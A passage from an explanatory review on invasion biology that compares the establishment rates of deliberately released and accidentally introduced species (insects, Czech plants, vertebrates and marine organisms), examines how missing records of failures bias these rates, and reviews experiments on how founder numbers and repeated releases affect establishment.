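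The two establishment rates also have different starting points. Biocontrol agents count as introduced because they have been released into the wild. An intercepted ant has only been imported, and the inspector may have stopped the only group of its species ever to arrive. The tens rule predicts that 1% of imported species establish, so 12% is high for accidental arrivals. If only half of the 232 ant species got past the border, the 28 that established would be 24% of the introduced species. But if inspectors missed another 232 species that arrived and failed to establish, the rate among all imported species would be only 6%.

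Ants may also be unusually good at establishing from small numbers. In many species, a queen mates before founding a colony and can start one alone, whereas other insects may need to find a mate after they arrive. If ants do have this advantage, the ant figures overstate how often cargo insects in general establish.

#### The gap per arriving group

The gap in establishment rates is probably much larger between single groups of insects than between species, because an accidental species may arrive many times before it establishes. Nobody knows how many times, so the calculation here rests on assumed figures. It assumes that 12% of accidental species eventually establish, and that all of them have the same chance each time a group gets past the border. If each BIOCAT introduction, with its 33% success rate, consists of ten separate releases, each release has about a 3.9% chance of establishing.

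| Accidental groups per species | Chance per accidental group | Advantage of a deliberate release |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3% | 3 times |
| 100 | 0.13% | 30 times |
| 1,000 | 0.013% | 300 times |

The beetle records suggest that the larger numbers may be more realistic, at least for some cargo insects. Inspectors intercepted each of the 444 species an average of 31 times. If they caught one arriving group in ten, about 280 groups of each species got through on average. But the number of interceptions varied widely between species, and the share of arriving groups that inspectors catch is unknown.

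A large gap per group could arise from group size alone, even if released insects are no better at colonising. Suppose a deliberate release contains 200 insects and an accidental group five. In the middle row of the table, the chance per individual would be about 0.02% for released insects and 0.03% for accidental ones, so the thirtyfold advantage per group would come entirely from group size. These numbers are invented, and an Allee effect would make a simple chance per individual misleading, but the experiments with leaf beetles show that group size can have a large effect.

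Vercken and colleagues suggest that planned and accidental introductions also tend to fail for different reasons. Many accidental arrivals probably die out early because the climate is wrong, food is missing or predators kill them. Specialists choose the site of a planned release, so when it fails, the cause is more likely to be small numbers, inbreeding or another weakness of the released population. If that is right, larger numbers should help a well-chosen biocontrol insect more than an accidental arrival.

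The best test would compare the same species arriving by both routes, and weed-control agents nearly allow this. Of the 468 agent species, 76 also reached countries where nobody had deliberately released them, either by spreading naturally or by travelling accidentally. iBiocontrol lists these unintentional introductions separately, but the list covers only places where the agents now live, so it doesn't count arrivals that died out.

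## Four routes compared in one country's plants

The figures for released insects and cargo insects come from records that different people compiled for different purposes. Czech botanists have recorded plants from all four routes in a single national list, including those that turned up in the wild and later vanished. Pyšek, Jarošík and Pergl (2011), in *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success*, used the list to compare 1,007 species that reached the Czech Republic after 1500.

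Elsewhere, researchers often count only the successes. Pyšek and colleagues cite figures showing that people had deliberately introduced more than 70% of the plants that naturalized in Australia between 1971 and 1995, and 65% of those in Florida. These percentages can't show that deliberate introduction helped, because deliberate introductions may have made up just as large a share of the plants that failed.

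### Sorting the plants by route and status

For plants, a release usually means someone sowed or planted the species outside gardens, for example for forestry, landscaping or beekeeping. Many species arrived by more than one route. The researchers counted each species under every route it used, so the 1,007 species produced 1,389 entries. If a plant escaped from gardens and also came in with grain, its establishment counts as a success for both routes, which makes the difference between them harder to see.

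The researchers took each plant's status from the national catalogue, which first appeared in 2002. Pyšek, Sádlo and colleagues use the usual definitions of casual and established plants in *Catalogue of alien plants of the Czech Republic (3rd edition)* (2022). They call an established plant invasive if it produces offspring far from the parent plants, whether or not it does harm.

Botanists find it easier to judge whether a plant has established than whether it is invasive. The catalogue listed 90 invasive plants in 2002, 61 in 2012 and 75 in 2022, while the total number of established plants, including the invasive ones, stayed between 469 and 492.

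### How often each route led to establishment

| Route | Species found in the wild | Established | Share established | Invasive | Share of established species that became invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 93 | 42 | 45% | 19 | 45% |
| Escape | 599 | 155 | 26% | 46 | 30% |
| Contaminant | 443 | 76 | 17% | 23 | 30% |
| Stowaway | 254 | 50 | 20% | 13 | 26% |

Taken together, the deliberate routes led to establishment in 28% of entries and the accidental routes in 18%, so the deliberate rate was about one and a half times as high. Both accidental routes had rates above the tens rule's 10% but within the 5–20% that Williamson allowed.

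Pyšek and colleagues interpret the results as a gradient in which success falls as human help becomes less direct. The gradient isn't perfect, since stowaways established slightly more often than contaminants, even though contaminants benefit from the trade in the goods that carry them. Most of the contrast comes from the released plants. If route made no difference, about 7 of them should have become invasive, but 19 did. The numbers of established and invasive escapes were close to what chance would produce.

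Even the modest advantage of escapes may come partly from releases. Many plants that people released into the wild had also escaped from cultivation, so they appear under both routes. If all 93 released species were also among the 599 escapes, removing them would leave 506 species, of which 113 (22%) established, barely more than the 20% for stowaways. The real overlap is probably smaller, but escaped garden plants that nobody also planted in the wild may have had little advantage over accidental arrivals.

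Once established, 30% of contaminants and 30% of escapes became invasive. This fits the nursery records, in which wide sales predicted establishment much better than invasion. The share for releases was 45%, but that figure is based on only 42 established species and on the less reliable of the two judgements. It would have been 31% if botanists had classed six of the 19 invasive species as merely established. A change of that size is plausible, because the catalogue's count of invasive plants fell by about a third between 2002 and 2012.

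### Other differences between the routes

The routes carried different kinds of plant. People had released 41.5% of the woody species in the study but only 4.2% of the others. The study included 135 woody species, so about 56 of the 93 released species must have been trees or shrubs. Roughly two-thirds of the contaminants were annuals. Comparing releases with contaminants is therefore largely a comparison of trees and shrubs with short-lived weeds, and the researchers did not adjust for this when they tested which plants had established or become invasive.

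The type of plant could explain some of the releases' success. In the 2022 catalogue, trees make up 12.8% of invasive plants but 4.7% of casual and established non-invasive ones. Foresters and landscapers also presumably plant trees where they expect them to grow, so releases may succeed partly because people chose suitable species and sites, and partly because of the planting itself.

Deliberately introduced plants also had a head start, with the midpoint of their recorded arrivals 17 to 28 years before that of accidental ones. Pyšek and colleagues split the 664 species with known dates into those that arrived before and after 1900, and found no significant difference between the two groups in how route related to success. That makes the head start a less likely explanation for the gap, but comparing two broad periods is a fairly crude check.

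Finally, botanists may have searched harder for contaminants. Records of them rose sharply in the 1960s and 1970s, probably because a new research department began studying plants in places such as railways, grain silos and wool factories. People looking there will find many plants that soon disappear, which lowers the success rate for contaminants.

Plants that arrived with wool show how large this effect might be. Pyšek (2005), in *Survival rates in the Czech Republic of introduced plants*, followed up 56 species that had arrived this way in the 1960s and found 18 (32%) still present. Some of the 18 may not have established, because the wool plants grew in gardens and the survivors, all annuals according to the plant health organisation EPPO, may depend on soil that gardeners keep disturbing. Even if all 38 missing species are among the study's 443 contaminants, removing them would raise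 the contaminants' success rate only from 17% to 19%, so closer searching for wool plants cannot account for much of the gap.

### How far the established plants spread

Deliberately introduced plants seem to have spread no more widely after establishing than accidental arrivals. The researchers divided the country into 679 grid cells of about 12 by 11 kilometres and counted the cells in which each species had appeared. The number of cells occupied was similar across routes, both among invasive species and among established species that were not invasive.

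Contaminants grew in more types of seminatural habitat, such as meadows and woodland, than species from the other routes did. Among established but non-invasive species, contaminants averaged 8.6 types and the others 3.9. Among invasive species, the averages were 4.4 and 2.9. The invasive figures look low because they are the model's estimates for species that have only just arrived, and the number of habitats a species grows in rises with time.

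Pyšek and colleagues suggest that contaminants disperse unusually well, since they had to reach the country without anyone choosing them. Traders distribute the contaminated goods widely, which gives the plants a chance to grow in many kinds of places. Selection may add to the effect. If contaminants get less help than planted species, those that establish are likely to be the hardiest, whereas planting may help some weaker species establish. But habitat data were available for only 276 species, and contaminants occupied more seminatural habitats but not more habitats overall.

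The researchers conclude that contaminants may be an even greater threat to natural areas than deliberately introduced plants. But in *Troubling travellers*, a study of established species in Europe, Pergl, Pyšek and colleagues (2017) found that released plants were more likely than contaminants to have known ecological impacts. They found no link between route of arrival and impact among mammals, freshwater fish or land invertebrates.

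These results are compatible because a weed can grow in many meadows without changing them much, while a tree can transform the few places where it grows. In the 2022 Czech catalogue, only two of the 40 invasive plants assessed for environmental impact received the highest rating, and both were trees. One of them, the black locust, adds nitrogen to the soil. Trees are also easy to notice and study, so their impacts may be better documented than those of small weeds.

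*Troubling travellers* also found that both plant and animal species with several routes of introduction were more likely to be harmful. This may simply be because they arrived in larger numbers.

### The plants that never left the garden

The Czech study includes only species that botanists had found in the wild. It leaves out garden plants that never escaped, so the 26% for escapes is the success rate after escape, not the rate for all cultivated species. If only one cultivated species in ten escaped, as the tens rule predicts, the 599 escapes would have come from 5,990 cultivated species. The 155 that established would be 2.6% of those cultivated species, far below the 17% for contaminants found in the wild.

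A survey of Czech gardens gives a better idea of how many plants escape. Botanists visited 174 towns, villages and other settlements and recorded 1,417 kinds of non-native ornamental plant (Pergl, Sádlo and colleagues, 2016, *Dark side of the fence*). Of these, 421 had escaped into the wild, including 160 that had established, or 11% of the total.

The survey covers plants that people grow in ordinary gardens and public spaces, and leaves out conifers and spring bulbs. Czech botanical gardens grow far more, about 18,000 species after the researchers merged varieties and synonyms. Different lists of cultivated plants therefore give very different success rates:

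| Starting point for the escape route | Species | Established | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in the wild (2011 study) | 599 | 155 | 26% |
| Grown in ordinary gardens (garden survey) | 1,417 | 160 | 11% |
| Cultivated, if one in ten escaped | 5,990 | 155 | 2.6% |
| Grown in botanical gardens | About 18,000 | 155 | 0.9% |

The last rate is too low as a guide to garden plants, because many species in botanical gardens are tropical plants kept in greenhouses. The 11% may be too high, since a recent survey would miss plants that failed and that gardeners then stopped growing. However, the checklist *Cultivated Non-Native Vascular Plants of Kazakhstan* (2026) gives a similar rate. Of the 286 cultivated plants it lists, 108 had appeared in the wild and 42 (15%) had established.

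How people grow a plant also seems to affect whether it establishes in Kazakhstan. Nine of 17 forage plants (53%) had established, compared with 14% of ornamentals and 7% of food plants. Farmers often sow forage plants over large areas of open land, which is much closer to a release than planting a shrub behind a fence. With only 17 forage plants, though, the exact share is uncertain.

The 2.6% and the 11% are measured from cultivation, whereas the contaminants' 17% is measured from when someone finds the plant growing wild, so these rates still don't show that contaminants establish more easily than garden plants. A fair comparison would also include every contaminant species that entered the country but never grew, or that died before a botanist saw it. If one in ten contaminant species that arrived was later found in the wild, the 17% would fall to 1.7%.

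Researchers have rarely counted accidental arrivals at the border. Pyšek and colleagues cite one exception, in which Lee and Chown estimated that passengers' luggage and cargo carry more than 1,400 seeds of 99 kinds of plant to Antarctica each field season, and that 30–50% of the seeds enter the environment. No such count exists for the contaminants in the Czech study, so their success rate per imported species is unknown.

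Failure to escape also differs from failure to survive. A contaminant seed that lands in a field has had a chance to grow there, but a garden shrub may never have dropped a seed anywhere suitable, and it may still escape decades from now.

Naturalization rates can mislead when species are counted from different starting points. *An Extensive Alien Plant Inventory from the Inhabited Areas of Galapagos* found that 14% of ornamental species had naturalized, compared with 96% of species with no human use. An ornamental entered the inventory as soon as someone planted it, while a plant with no use usually had to be growing on its own before anyone could record it, so the 96% figure does not mean that such plants almost always succeed. Despite these percentages, just over half of the naturalized species had escaped from cultivation.

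### A later catalogue with the opposite result

Pyšek and colleagues say that the results in the 2022 catalogue do not appear to confirm the main finding of the 2011 study. The catalogue divides routes only into intentional and unintentional. Of the 859 plants introduced intentionally, 232 (27%) established, compared with 303 (39%) of the 772 introduced unintentionally.

However, the two studies cover different plants. The catalogue includes 385 that arrived before 1500, many of them weeds that came with early farming. Of these early arrivals, 59% are established, compared with 22% of later ones, because most of the early arrivals that died out left no record.

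The catalogue doesn't report how many ancient plants came by each route, but an example shows that these plants could reverse the result. Suppose 190 of the 228 established ancient plants and 30 of the 157 casual ones arrived by accident, people brought the rest deliberately, and we ignore plants counted under both routes. Removing all the ancient arrivals would then leave success rates of 28% for intentional introductions and 20% for unintentional ones, close to the 2011 figures.

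The catalogue also defines routes more broadly, to include how a plant first spread within the country as well as how it arrived. A garden plant that a river carried downstream could therefore also count as an unintentional introduction. The 2011 study is the better test of the four routes because it excludes the ancient plants, but its result depends on which failures botanists recorded.

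## What gets counted: failures missing from the records

Czech botanists could compare the four routes only because they had recorded plants that appeared in the wild and then vanished. Most lists of non-native species leave out many such failures, which makes introductions look more successful than they were. Much of the evidence against the tens rule comes from these lists. The omission inflates the success rate of accidental arrivals far more than that of deliberate introductions, so it can hide an advantage of deliberate introduction or even make it look like a disadvantage.

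### The high rates for vertebrates

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined all the freshwater fish, mammals and birds native to Europe or North America and found that people had introduced about 5% of them to the other continent. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of those spread. About one introduced species in four therefore became invasive, whereas the tens rule predicts one in a hundred. Success did not clearly differ between the two directions of introduction.

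Jeschke told the Cary Institute, an ecological research centre in New York State, that they chose larger vertebrates because historical records cover their introductions better. He added that people had often introduced these animals on purpose. The 50% rate is therefore a poor guide to accidental arrivals.

Worldwide figures are at least as high. Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that 79% of introduced mammals and 50% of introduced birds had established, averaged across islands and continents. He had no worldwide data on how many animals people released, so he couldn't tell whether mammals did better because of larger releases. In another global dataset, cited in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, 744 of 1,466 bird introductions failed, so 49% succeeded. The similar bird figures don't show that the records are complete,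 because datasets that draw on the same histories can miss the same failures.

For amphibians and reptiles, the success rate depends on how researchers calculate the average. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) reports mean success rates of 67% for amphibians and 62% for reptiles. But its data contain 206 successful and 165 failed introductions of amphibians, a success rate of 56%, and 560 successful and 641 failed introductions of reptiles, a rate of 47%.

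The means are probably higher because they give the same weight to places or species with few records as to those with many. Suppose one island has one recorded introduction, which succeeded, and another has 100, of which 40 succeeded. The mean of the two rates is 70%, although only 41 of the 101 introductions (about 41%) succeeded. If places with few records are also those where failures went unnoticed, averaging this way makes the bias worse.

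Jeschke and Pyšek's review, with its average of more than 40% for introduced species, also relies heavily on vertebrates. Of the tests that covered a single group of organisms and any step from import to spread, 34 were of vertebrates, 21 of plants and 8 of invertebrates. The reviewers say this is because failed introductions are best known for mammals and birds.

### How many failures would have to be missing

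Critics of these figures argue that even the vertebrate records are too incomplete to test the tens rule. Rodriguez-Cabal, Barrios-Garcia and Simberloff challenged Jeschke's worldwide analysis in 2009, and he replied in the same journal. Jeschke and Pyšek later cited both sides of the exchange to support the point that the number of species that failed to establish is often unknown. Zenni and Nuñez (2012), in *The elephant in the room*, note that many reports treat failed invasions as anecdotes or ignore them.

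In 2013 Williamson, who had helped propose the tens rule, worked with Rodriguez-Cabal and Simberloff to recount birds introduced to Hawaii and Britain. They compared their data with an earlier study's and concluded that the study had overestimated success, because it lacked information about failed introductions and because people tend to report species that become invasive more than those that do not.

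The second fault mainly inflates the share of established species that become invasive. It could also lower the calculated establishment rate if people overlook established birds that remain scarce. Leaving failures out of the records can only raise that rate.

The recount makes a bias in the records hard to deny, but a biased rate can still be well above 10%. The size of the bias depends on how much more often people record successes than failures. It is easiest to work with odds, meaning the number of successes for each failure:

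recorded odds = true odds × (share of successes recorded ÷ share of failures recorded)

If the true rate is 10%, there is one success for every nine failures. If people record every success but only one failure in nine, the list has one failure for each success and shows a rate of 50%.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the true rate from the published one. The next table shows the results, assuming that every success is on record and some failures are missing.

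| Group | Rate on record | True rate if half of failures are missing | True rate if nine in ten are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Jeschke) | 50% | 33% | 9% |
| Reptiles (Ferreira and colleagues) | 62% | 45% | 14% |
| Amphibians (Ferreira and colleagues) | 67% | 50% | 17% |
| Mammals (Jeschke) | 79% | 65% | 27% |

The tens rule would be right for birds only if almost nine in ten failures were missing from the records, and for mammals only if about 97 in 100 were. Gaps that large seem unlikely for animals that people bought, shipped and released on purpose, since someone usually had a reason to keep records. They are more plausible for escapes, because owners rarely report escaped pets to zoologists.

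For example, Moulton and Cropper's database lists 36 successes and 32 failures among birds introduced to Hawaii. For the true success rate to be 10%, there would have to be 324 failures, 292 of them missing from the database. Hawaii may well have dozens of unrecorded failures, but nearly 300 is a lot for a place where zoologists have studied bird introductions for decades.

Records may also be more complete for some kinds of bird than for others. Moulton and colleagues found that perching birds, the group that includes songbirds, had succeeded significantly more often in Hawaii than pigeons or game birds. The reason is unknown, but uneven recording could contribute. A game agency is likely to record what happened to the partridges it released, whereas a few escaped cage birds may go unnoticed unless they breed.

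#### A rough estimate of the bias

Better records seem to give lower establishment rates. Ferreira and colleagues looked separately at Europe and North America, where they presumed the data were good, and found lower establishment success there than worldwide, though still higher than 10%.

The best-documented deliberate introductions also suggest that missing failures inflate the recorded success rates. About 28% of the bird species introduced to New Zealand established, as did 29% of the kinds of bird in the American game programme and 33% of the introductions of insects against other insects. These records have faults too, as the dispute over New Zealand's bird counts showed, but they include many failures. If the true rate for birds worldwide is also about 30%, a recorded rate of 50% would mean that a little over half of the failures are missing. Incomplete records would then account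 for about 20 of the 40 percentage points by which the rate for Jeschke's birds exceeds the tens rule's 10%.

That estimate is rough, and it may not apply to other groups. Missing failures also don't seem to be the only reason for high rates. If they were, the groups with the best records should have the lowest rates, but in Jeschke and Pyšek's review, vertebrates passed each step about twice as often, on average, as plants and invertebrates. Vertebrates may establish more easily, or people may have chosen and looked after them better. Either way, one in ten is probably too low for vertebrates that people release on purpose, even after a generous allowance for missing failures.

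### Failures recorded as successes

Some failures are recorded as successes. In *Successful population establishment from small introductions appears to be less common than believed*, Corbett King and Reed could confirm only two of 23 reported successes from releases of fewer than 30 birds. They give several examples of failures listed as successes, including a release of 18 cattle egrets in Australia. Researchers had counted it as a success because the species now lives there, but the released birds apparently disappeared, and the present population may descend from egrets that flew there unaided.

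Several releases can also be recorded as one introduction. The literature lists ten Australian magpies released in Auckland in 1867, and one more in 1870, as a single successful introduction. Corbett King and Reed found at least six other releases of magpies in New Zealand within a decade of the first. Nobody knows how many of these seven releases succeeded. If only one did, the success rate per release was 14%, but a list with a single entry for the magpie shows 100%.

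The number of recorded successes also depends on when researchers count. Crested mynas, a kind of starling, established around Vancouver in the 1890s. They numbered about 20,000 in the late 1920s, then declined and died out in 2003. A researcher would have recorded the introduction as a success at any time in the twentieth century but would record it as a failure today. The Cape Barren goose in New Zealand also appears as a success in one published analysis, although it has since died out there.

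Even basic facts can change when writers copy from one another. A later compendium states that the myna was "certainly known" to be in British Columbia in 1894, but the wording in the source it cites is "certainly unknown".

Success also makes a small introduction memorable. *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* describes how five muskrats escaped from a farm near Prague in 1905 and founded a population that spread across Europe in less than three decades. Ecologists still cite the case. If five muskrats had escaped from another farm and died that winter, probably no one would have written about them. We therefore can't learn much from such stories about how often five escaped animals establish a population.

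### Marine species that arrive by ship

Most non-native marine species are accidental arrivals. Ships carry animals and seaweeds on their hulls and in ballast water, and other species arrive with farmed shellfish or through the Suez Canal. If choice and care help a species to establish, and if the records were complete, marine species should establish less often than birds, but in the records they establish much more often.

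Coppis and Gittenberger (2024), in *Seventies Rule for the Establishment of Non-Native Marine Species*, compiled 27 published lists containing 1,959 species, of which 1,275 remained after they removed groups that the lists covered unevenly. Their main analysis covers species first detected between 1991 and 2020 in 16 regions of the north-east Atlantic and the Mediterranean. On average, 76% of the newly detected species in a region had established, with rates ranging from 52% on France's Mediterranean coast to 94% in Turkey's part of the Aegean. Lists from other seas gave similar results, with 77% in the Baltic, 73% in both New Zealand and South Africa, and 67% in Brazil.

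Coppis and Gittenberger propose a "Seventies Rule" for the region in place of the tens rule. For comparison, *Introduction pathways and establishment rates of invasive aquatic species in Europe* gives an average establishment rate of 63% for 123 aquatic species in six countries. The most frequently introduced aquatic species in Europe are freshwater fish, many of them stocked on purpose.

#### Why detected species are already succeeding

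The 76% is a share of the species that somebody noticed. Coppis and Gittenberger avoid calling it the share of introduced species that establish, because many introductions may go unnoticed.

Biologists are much more likely to record a newly arrived species that is multiplying than one that is dying out. Larvae from a ship's hull might settle on a floating dock in summer, then die in the first cold winter or grow up without a mate. A biologist who examines the dock will record the species only if the animals are still alive, common enough to turn up in a sample and distinctive enough to identify.

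Surveys can miss nearly all the species that arrive and fail to establish. Suppose biologists survey a harbour once a year and have a 20% chance of finding a newcomer that is present. A species that survives for only six weeks has about a 12% chance of being there on the survey day, so its chance of being recorded is about 2%. A species that establishes is there for every survey, so its chance of being recorded is 89% after ten years and 99% after twenty.

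Common species are also easier to find than rare ones, so the real difference could be larger. More frequent surveys would make it smaller.

The definition of success raises the rate further. Coppis and Gittenberger assumed that evidence of establishment always involved sightings over several years. For the Netherlands and Ireland, they also counted a species as established if it was seen repeatedly in the same place in different years. But a species that ships brought to a port every summer could pass this test even if it died there every winter. The Netherlands has one of the highest rates, 93%, though the looser test is only one possible reason.

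#### Species left out of the marine figure

The New Zealand list included 86 species that biologists had found only on the hulls of vessels. Coppis and Gittenberger reasonably removed them, since a barnacle still attached to a ship has not settled in the harbour. But those 86 are a rare record of species that reach a port and are never found living in it. An establishment rate calculated from all arrivals would have to include them.

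They also removed 275 fish species, mainly because so many had entered the Mediterranean through the Suez Canal. Fish seem to have established less often than the species they kept. Of the fish, 130 appeared as established on at least one list and 190 as not established on at least one. Fish may find it harder to establish, or the lists may include more of their failures. A fisherman who catches a single strange fish may well report it, whereas few people would notice a strange worm on a dock.

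#### Monitoring and climate

Some errors lower the marine rates. Establishment can take years to confirm, so a few recent arrivals may have established without anyone reporting it yet. Coppis and Gittenberger also suggest that the Dutch rate is high partly because biologists there check likely sites every season and overlook fewer established populations. France has no comparable programme, which may help explain the low figure on its Mediterranean coast. They infer that the Seventies Rule could underestimate establishment where monitoring is limited.

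That is possible, but closer monitoring should also reveal more species that survive only briefly, which would lower the rate. Misclassified species can add at most 24 percentage points to an average of 76%, because the rate cannot exceed 100%, but there is no such limit on the number of failures missing from the lists.

Recording doesn't explain all the differences between regions. Average rates were 76% in the north-east Atlantic and 85% in the eastern Mediterranean, but only 66% in the waters between them. Those waters are probably too cold for some newcomers and too warm for others. For example, the shrimp *Penaeus aztecus* is common in the eastern Mediterranean and has reached a French port near Marseille, but has apparently not established there. Climate seems to affect marine species much as it affected chukars in the United States, and the lists can show this even if their overall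 rates are too high.

### How missing failures can reverse a comparison

Suppose 100 species arrive in a region by accident, 5 establish and 95 die out. If biologists survey once a year and each failure has the 2% chance of detection calculated above, they will eventually list all 5 successes but only about 2 of the failures. The recorded establishment rate would then be 5 out of 7, or 71%, although the true rate is 5%.

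Now suppose people deliberately release 100 species in the same region and record half the failures. The table shows the results if these species establish at the same rate as the accidental arrivals, and if they establish at six times that rate.

| Route | Species introduced | Established | Failures recorded | True rate | Rate on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental | 100 | 5 | 2 of 95 | 5% | 71% |
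| Deliberate, equally successful | 100 | 5 | About 48 of 95 | 5% | 9% |
| Deliberate, six times as successful | 100 | 30 | 35 of 70 | 30% | 46% |

In the last row, deliberate introductions succeed six times as often as accidental ones, but in the records the accidental arrivals have a much higher success rate. Missing half of the failures doubles the recorded odds of success, while missing 93 of 95 multiplies them by almost 48. The records for deliberate introductions can therefore have large gaps and still be much closer to the true success rate than the records for accidental arrivals.

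Unrecorded failures could explain why the marine figure is 76% and the bird figure is 50%, so the difference is not evidence that either stowaways or released animals establish more easily. The true marine rate is unknown. Biologists would record a rate of 76% if the true rate were 30% and they noticed about 14% of failures, if it were 10% and they noticed 3.5%, or if it were 5% and they noticed 1.7%. Nobody has counted enough marine failures to estimate the true rate, and the same is true of the cargo insects that border inspectors never find.

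#### Which rate to use

The marine figure is still useful for the purpose Coppis and Gittenberger intended. A harbour manager who finds a new sea squirt on a dock must decide whether to remove it immediately or wait to see if it dies out. The species has already been detected, so 76% is about the right estimate of its chance of establishing, and it would be a mistake to wait on the assumption that nine in ten newcomers die out.

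Jeschke (2011), in *What we know and don't know about invasive vertebrates in Europe*, points out that policymakers considering border controls against accidental introductions need to know what share of introduced species will become invasive, so that they can compare costs and benefits. The vertebrate studies he cites against the tens rule mostly can't provide that figure, because many of those animals were introduced deliberately, and lists of detected marine species can't provide it either. In the example above, a government that expected 71 of the next 100 accidental species to establish, instead of 5, would overestimate the benefit of keeping them out about fourteenfold.

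To measure how often accidental arrivals establish, researchers would have to record species before knowing which ones succeed. They could sample the hulls and ballast water of arriving ships, list every species they found and search the harbour for those species over the following years. New Zealand's 86 hull-only species could start such a list.

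## Numbers, choice of species and care: what produces the gap

Deliberate introductions established more often than accidental ones in the 2011 Czech plant study and, less clearly, among insects. Larger and repeated releases, the choice of species and place, and care afterwards could all contribute to the gap. Most programmes combined several of these factors, so their success rates can't show which one mattered. Experiments and large statistical comparisons can separate some of the factors, and the evidence is strongest for the size and number of releases.

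### How many individuals it takes

Cassey, Delean and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting the null model for biological invasions*, screened about 3,000 papers and found 56 studies that tested whether greater propagule pressure makes establishment more likely. Those studies reported 96 relationships (61 for vertebrates, 25 for invertebrates and 10 for plants). The average effect was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.44, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

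Eight of the studies used New Zealand's birds, which critics had suspected of producing the whole pattern. The effect in those studies was somewhat stronger than average, but the difference was within the margin of error. The effect was weaker in plants than in animals, perhaps because many plants can reproduce without a mate.

Cassey and colleagues combined the raw data from 11 experiments in which researchers had founded populations of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in the number of founders multiplied the odds of establishment by about 11. Most of the change came between 10 and 100 individuals, with groups usually failing near the bottom of that range and usually succeeding near the top. For example, if 10 founders have a 25% chance of establishing, 100 have about a 79% chance and 1,000 have about a 98% chance.

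The slope is much gentler in the historical bird records. In the 2020 reply to Moulton and Cropper, a tenfold increase in birds released multiplied the odds of establishment by about 2.6. Experiments compare groups of one species under the same conditions, whereas the bird records mix many species and places. The bird records also include many releases far above 100 birds, where the curve is nearly flat. Across the 56 studies, the measured effect was weaker when release sizes ranged into the thousands.

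The range of 10 to 100 is probably too low for permanent establishment in the wild, because the experiments counted a population as successful if it lasted a set period longer than one generation. However, Cassey and colleagues cite a similar critical range for bird introductions worldwide. They also found that numbers had smaller effects in analyses that controlled for other factors, so a simple correlation between numbers and success may overstate their effect.

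Canadian biological control programmes seem to have needed far more individuals. The National Academies cite a 1975 review in which 9% of species established when people released fewer than 5,000 insects in total, compared with 79% when they released at least 30,000. These totals cover many sites, so the number at any one site was much smaller. Where releases averaged at least 800 insects per site, 65% of species established, compared with 15% where they averaged fewer. Programmes may also have kept releasing the species that were already doing well.

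### Why small groups die out

The simplest danger is that every member of a small group dies by chance before breeding. The group may also, by chance, have too few males or too few females. If four birds are each equally likely to be male or female, there is a 12.5% chance that all four are the same sex. With ten birds, the chance is 0.2%. According to the National Academies, a commonly cited threshold for species with separate sexes is about 50 individuals, above which these chance events are no longer a serious threat.

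Bad years threaten larger populations too. When conditions vary normally from year to year, a population's expected survival time rises roughly in proportion to its size. When there are also rare catastrophes, such as floods and fires, survival time may rise only with the logarithm of population size. Going from 100 to 1,000 individuals would then add no more time than going from 10 to 100.

Fast growth protects a new population better than a large founding group does. The National Academies describe simulations in which plant populations growing by more than 20% a year on average were vulnerable only to extreme variation. A species grows faster in a place that suits it, so it spends less time at a dangerously small size, and people may need to release fewer individuals.

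Inbreeding takes longer to do harm. In a small population, relatives soon mate with one another, and their young are more likely to inherit two copies of a harmful gene. Vercken and colleagues founded 108 laboratory populations of a parasitic wasp with 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 mated females and gave them either a small or a large supply of moth eggs to breed in. Where eggs were scarce, populations with few founders were more likely to die out, but the difference appeared only in the third to fifth generations. The researchers suspect a genetic cause.

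Losing genetic variety does not always harm an introduced species. Argentine ants in California vary less genetically than those in Argentina, where colonies compete with one another. The Californian ants are worse at telling nestmates from strangers, so their colonies fight less and reach high densities.

Besides a shortage of mates, Allee effects can arise because a small group is less able to defend itself against predators or exploit its food plant. In Grevstad's simulations of insect releases, a few poor seasons could push even a large colony below the size at which it could recover, and Allee effects and poor seasons together did more damage than the sum of their separate effects.

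Releasing more individuals at once protects well against chance deaths, inbreeding and a shortage of mates. It protects less well against bad years, and it doesn't help at all in a place where the species can't reproduce fast enough to replace those that die.

### One large release or several small ones

In the Canadian programmes, 70% of the species released at least ten times became established, compared with 10% of those released less often. But more releases usually mean more individuals, so this comparison can't separate the effect of repeated releases from the effect of numbers.

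In *Parsing propagule pressure*, Koontz, Oldfather and colleagues (2018) separated the effect of the number of introductions from that of the total number of beetles introduced by keeping the total the same for every population. They founded 842 populations of red flour beetles in small plastic boxes, with 20 beetles for each. Some boxes received all 20 in the first generation. Others received 10 in each of the first two generations, five in each of the first four, or four in each of the first five. The beetles lived mainly on corn flour, on which a population was expected to grow by about 20% per generation. On their usual wheat flour, it more than tripled. In half of the treatments, food quality varied randomly between generations.

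By the seventh generation, about 98% of the populations that had received five releases of four beetles were still alive, compared with about 80% of those that had received one release of 20 or two releases of 10. This comparison is biased towards repeated releases, because populations founded by a single release had gone seven generations without new beetles, while those with five releases had gone only three. When the researchers instead checked each population three generations after its last release, 99% of those with five releases had survived, which was not significantly different from the survival rate after a single release of 20. Survival was lowest, at 92%, after two releases of 10.

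Repeated releases helped mainly by giving failed populations another start. Of the 602 populations that received more than one release, 104 died out and then restarted when more beetles arrived. Twelve of these restarted at least twice. Varying the food made little difference to survival, although populations grew larger when the food was constant.

The benefit of small releases may not extend to species that struggle to find mates. The researchers assumed that female beetles had mated before they arrived, so a group of four could breed without finding partners. Koontz and colleagues cite an experiment with a small freshwater crustacean in which one large introduction did better than several small ones with the same total. They also cite simulations in which small releases did better without an Allee effect and large ones did better with one. So the evidence doesn't favour either method in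 general for a given total.

Accidental arrivals can also restart a failed population if ships keep bringing the same species to the same port. But a release programme has an advantage because it can return to the same site soon after a failure with enough individuals to try again.

### Choosing the species and the place

The 2019 global bird analysis by Redding and colleagues, cited in the reply to Moulton and Cropper, covers 4,346 introductions of 708 species. With about six introductions per species, the researchers could compare how the same species fared in different places. They sorted the possible influences into features of the location, the species and the introduction event, such as how many birds people released.

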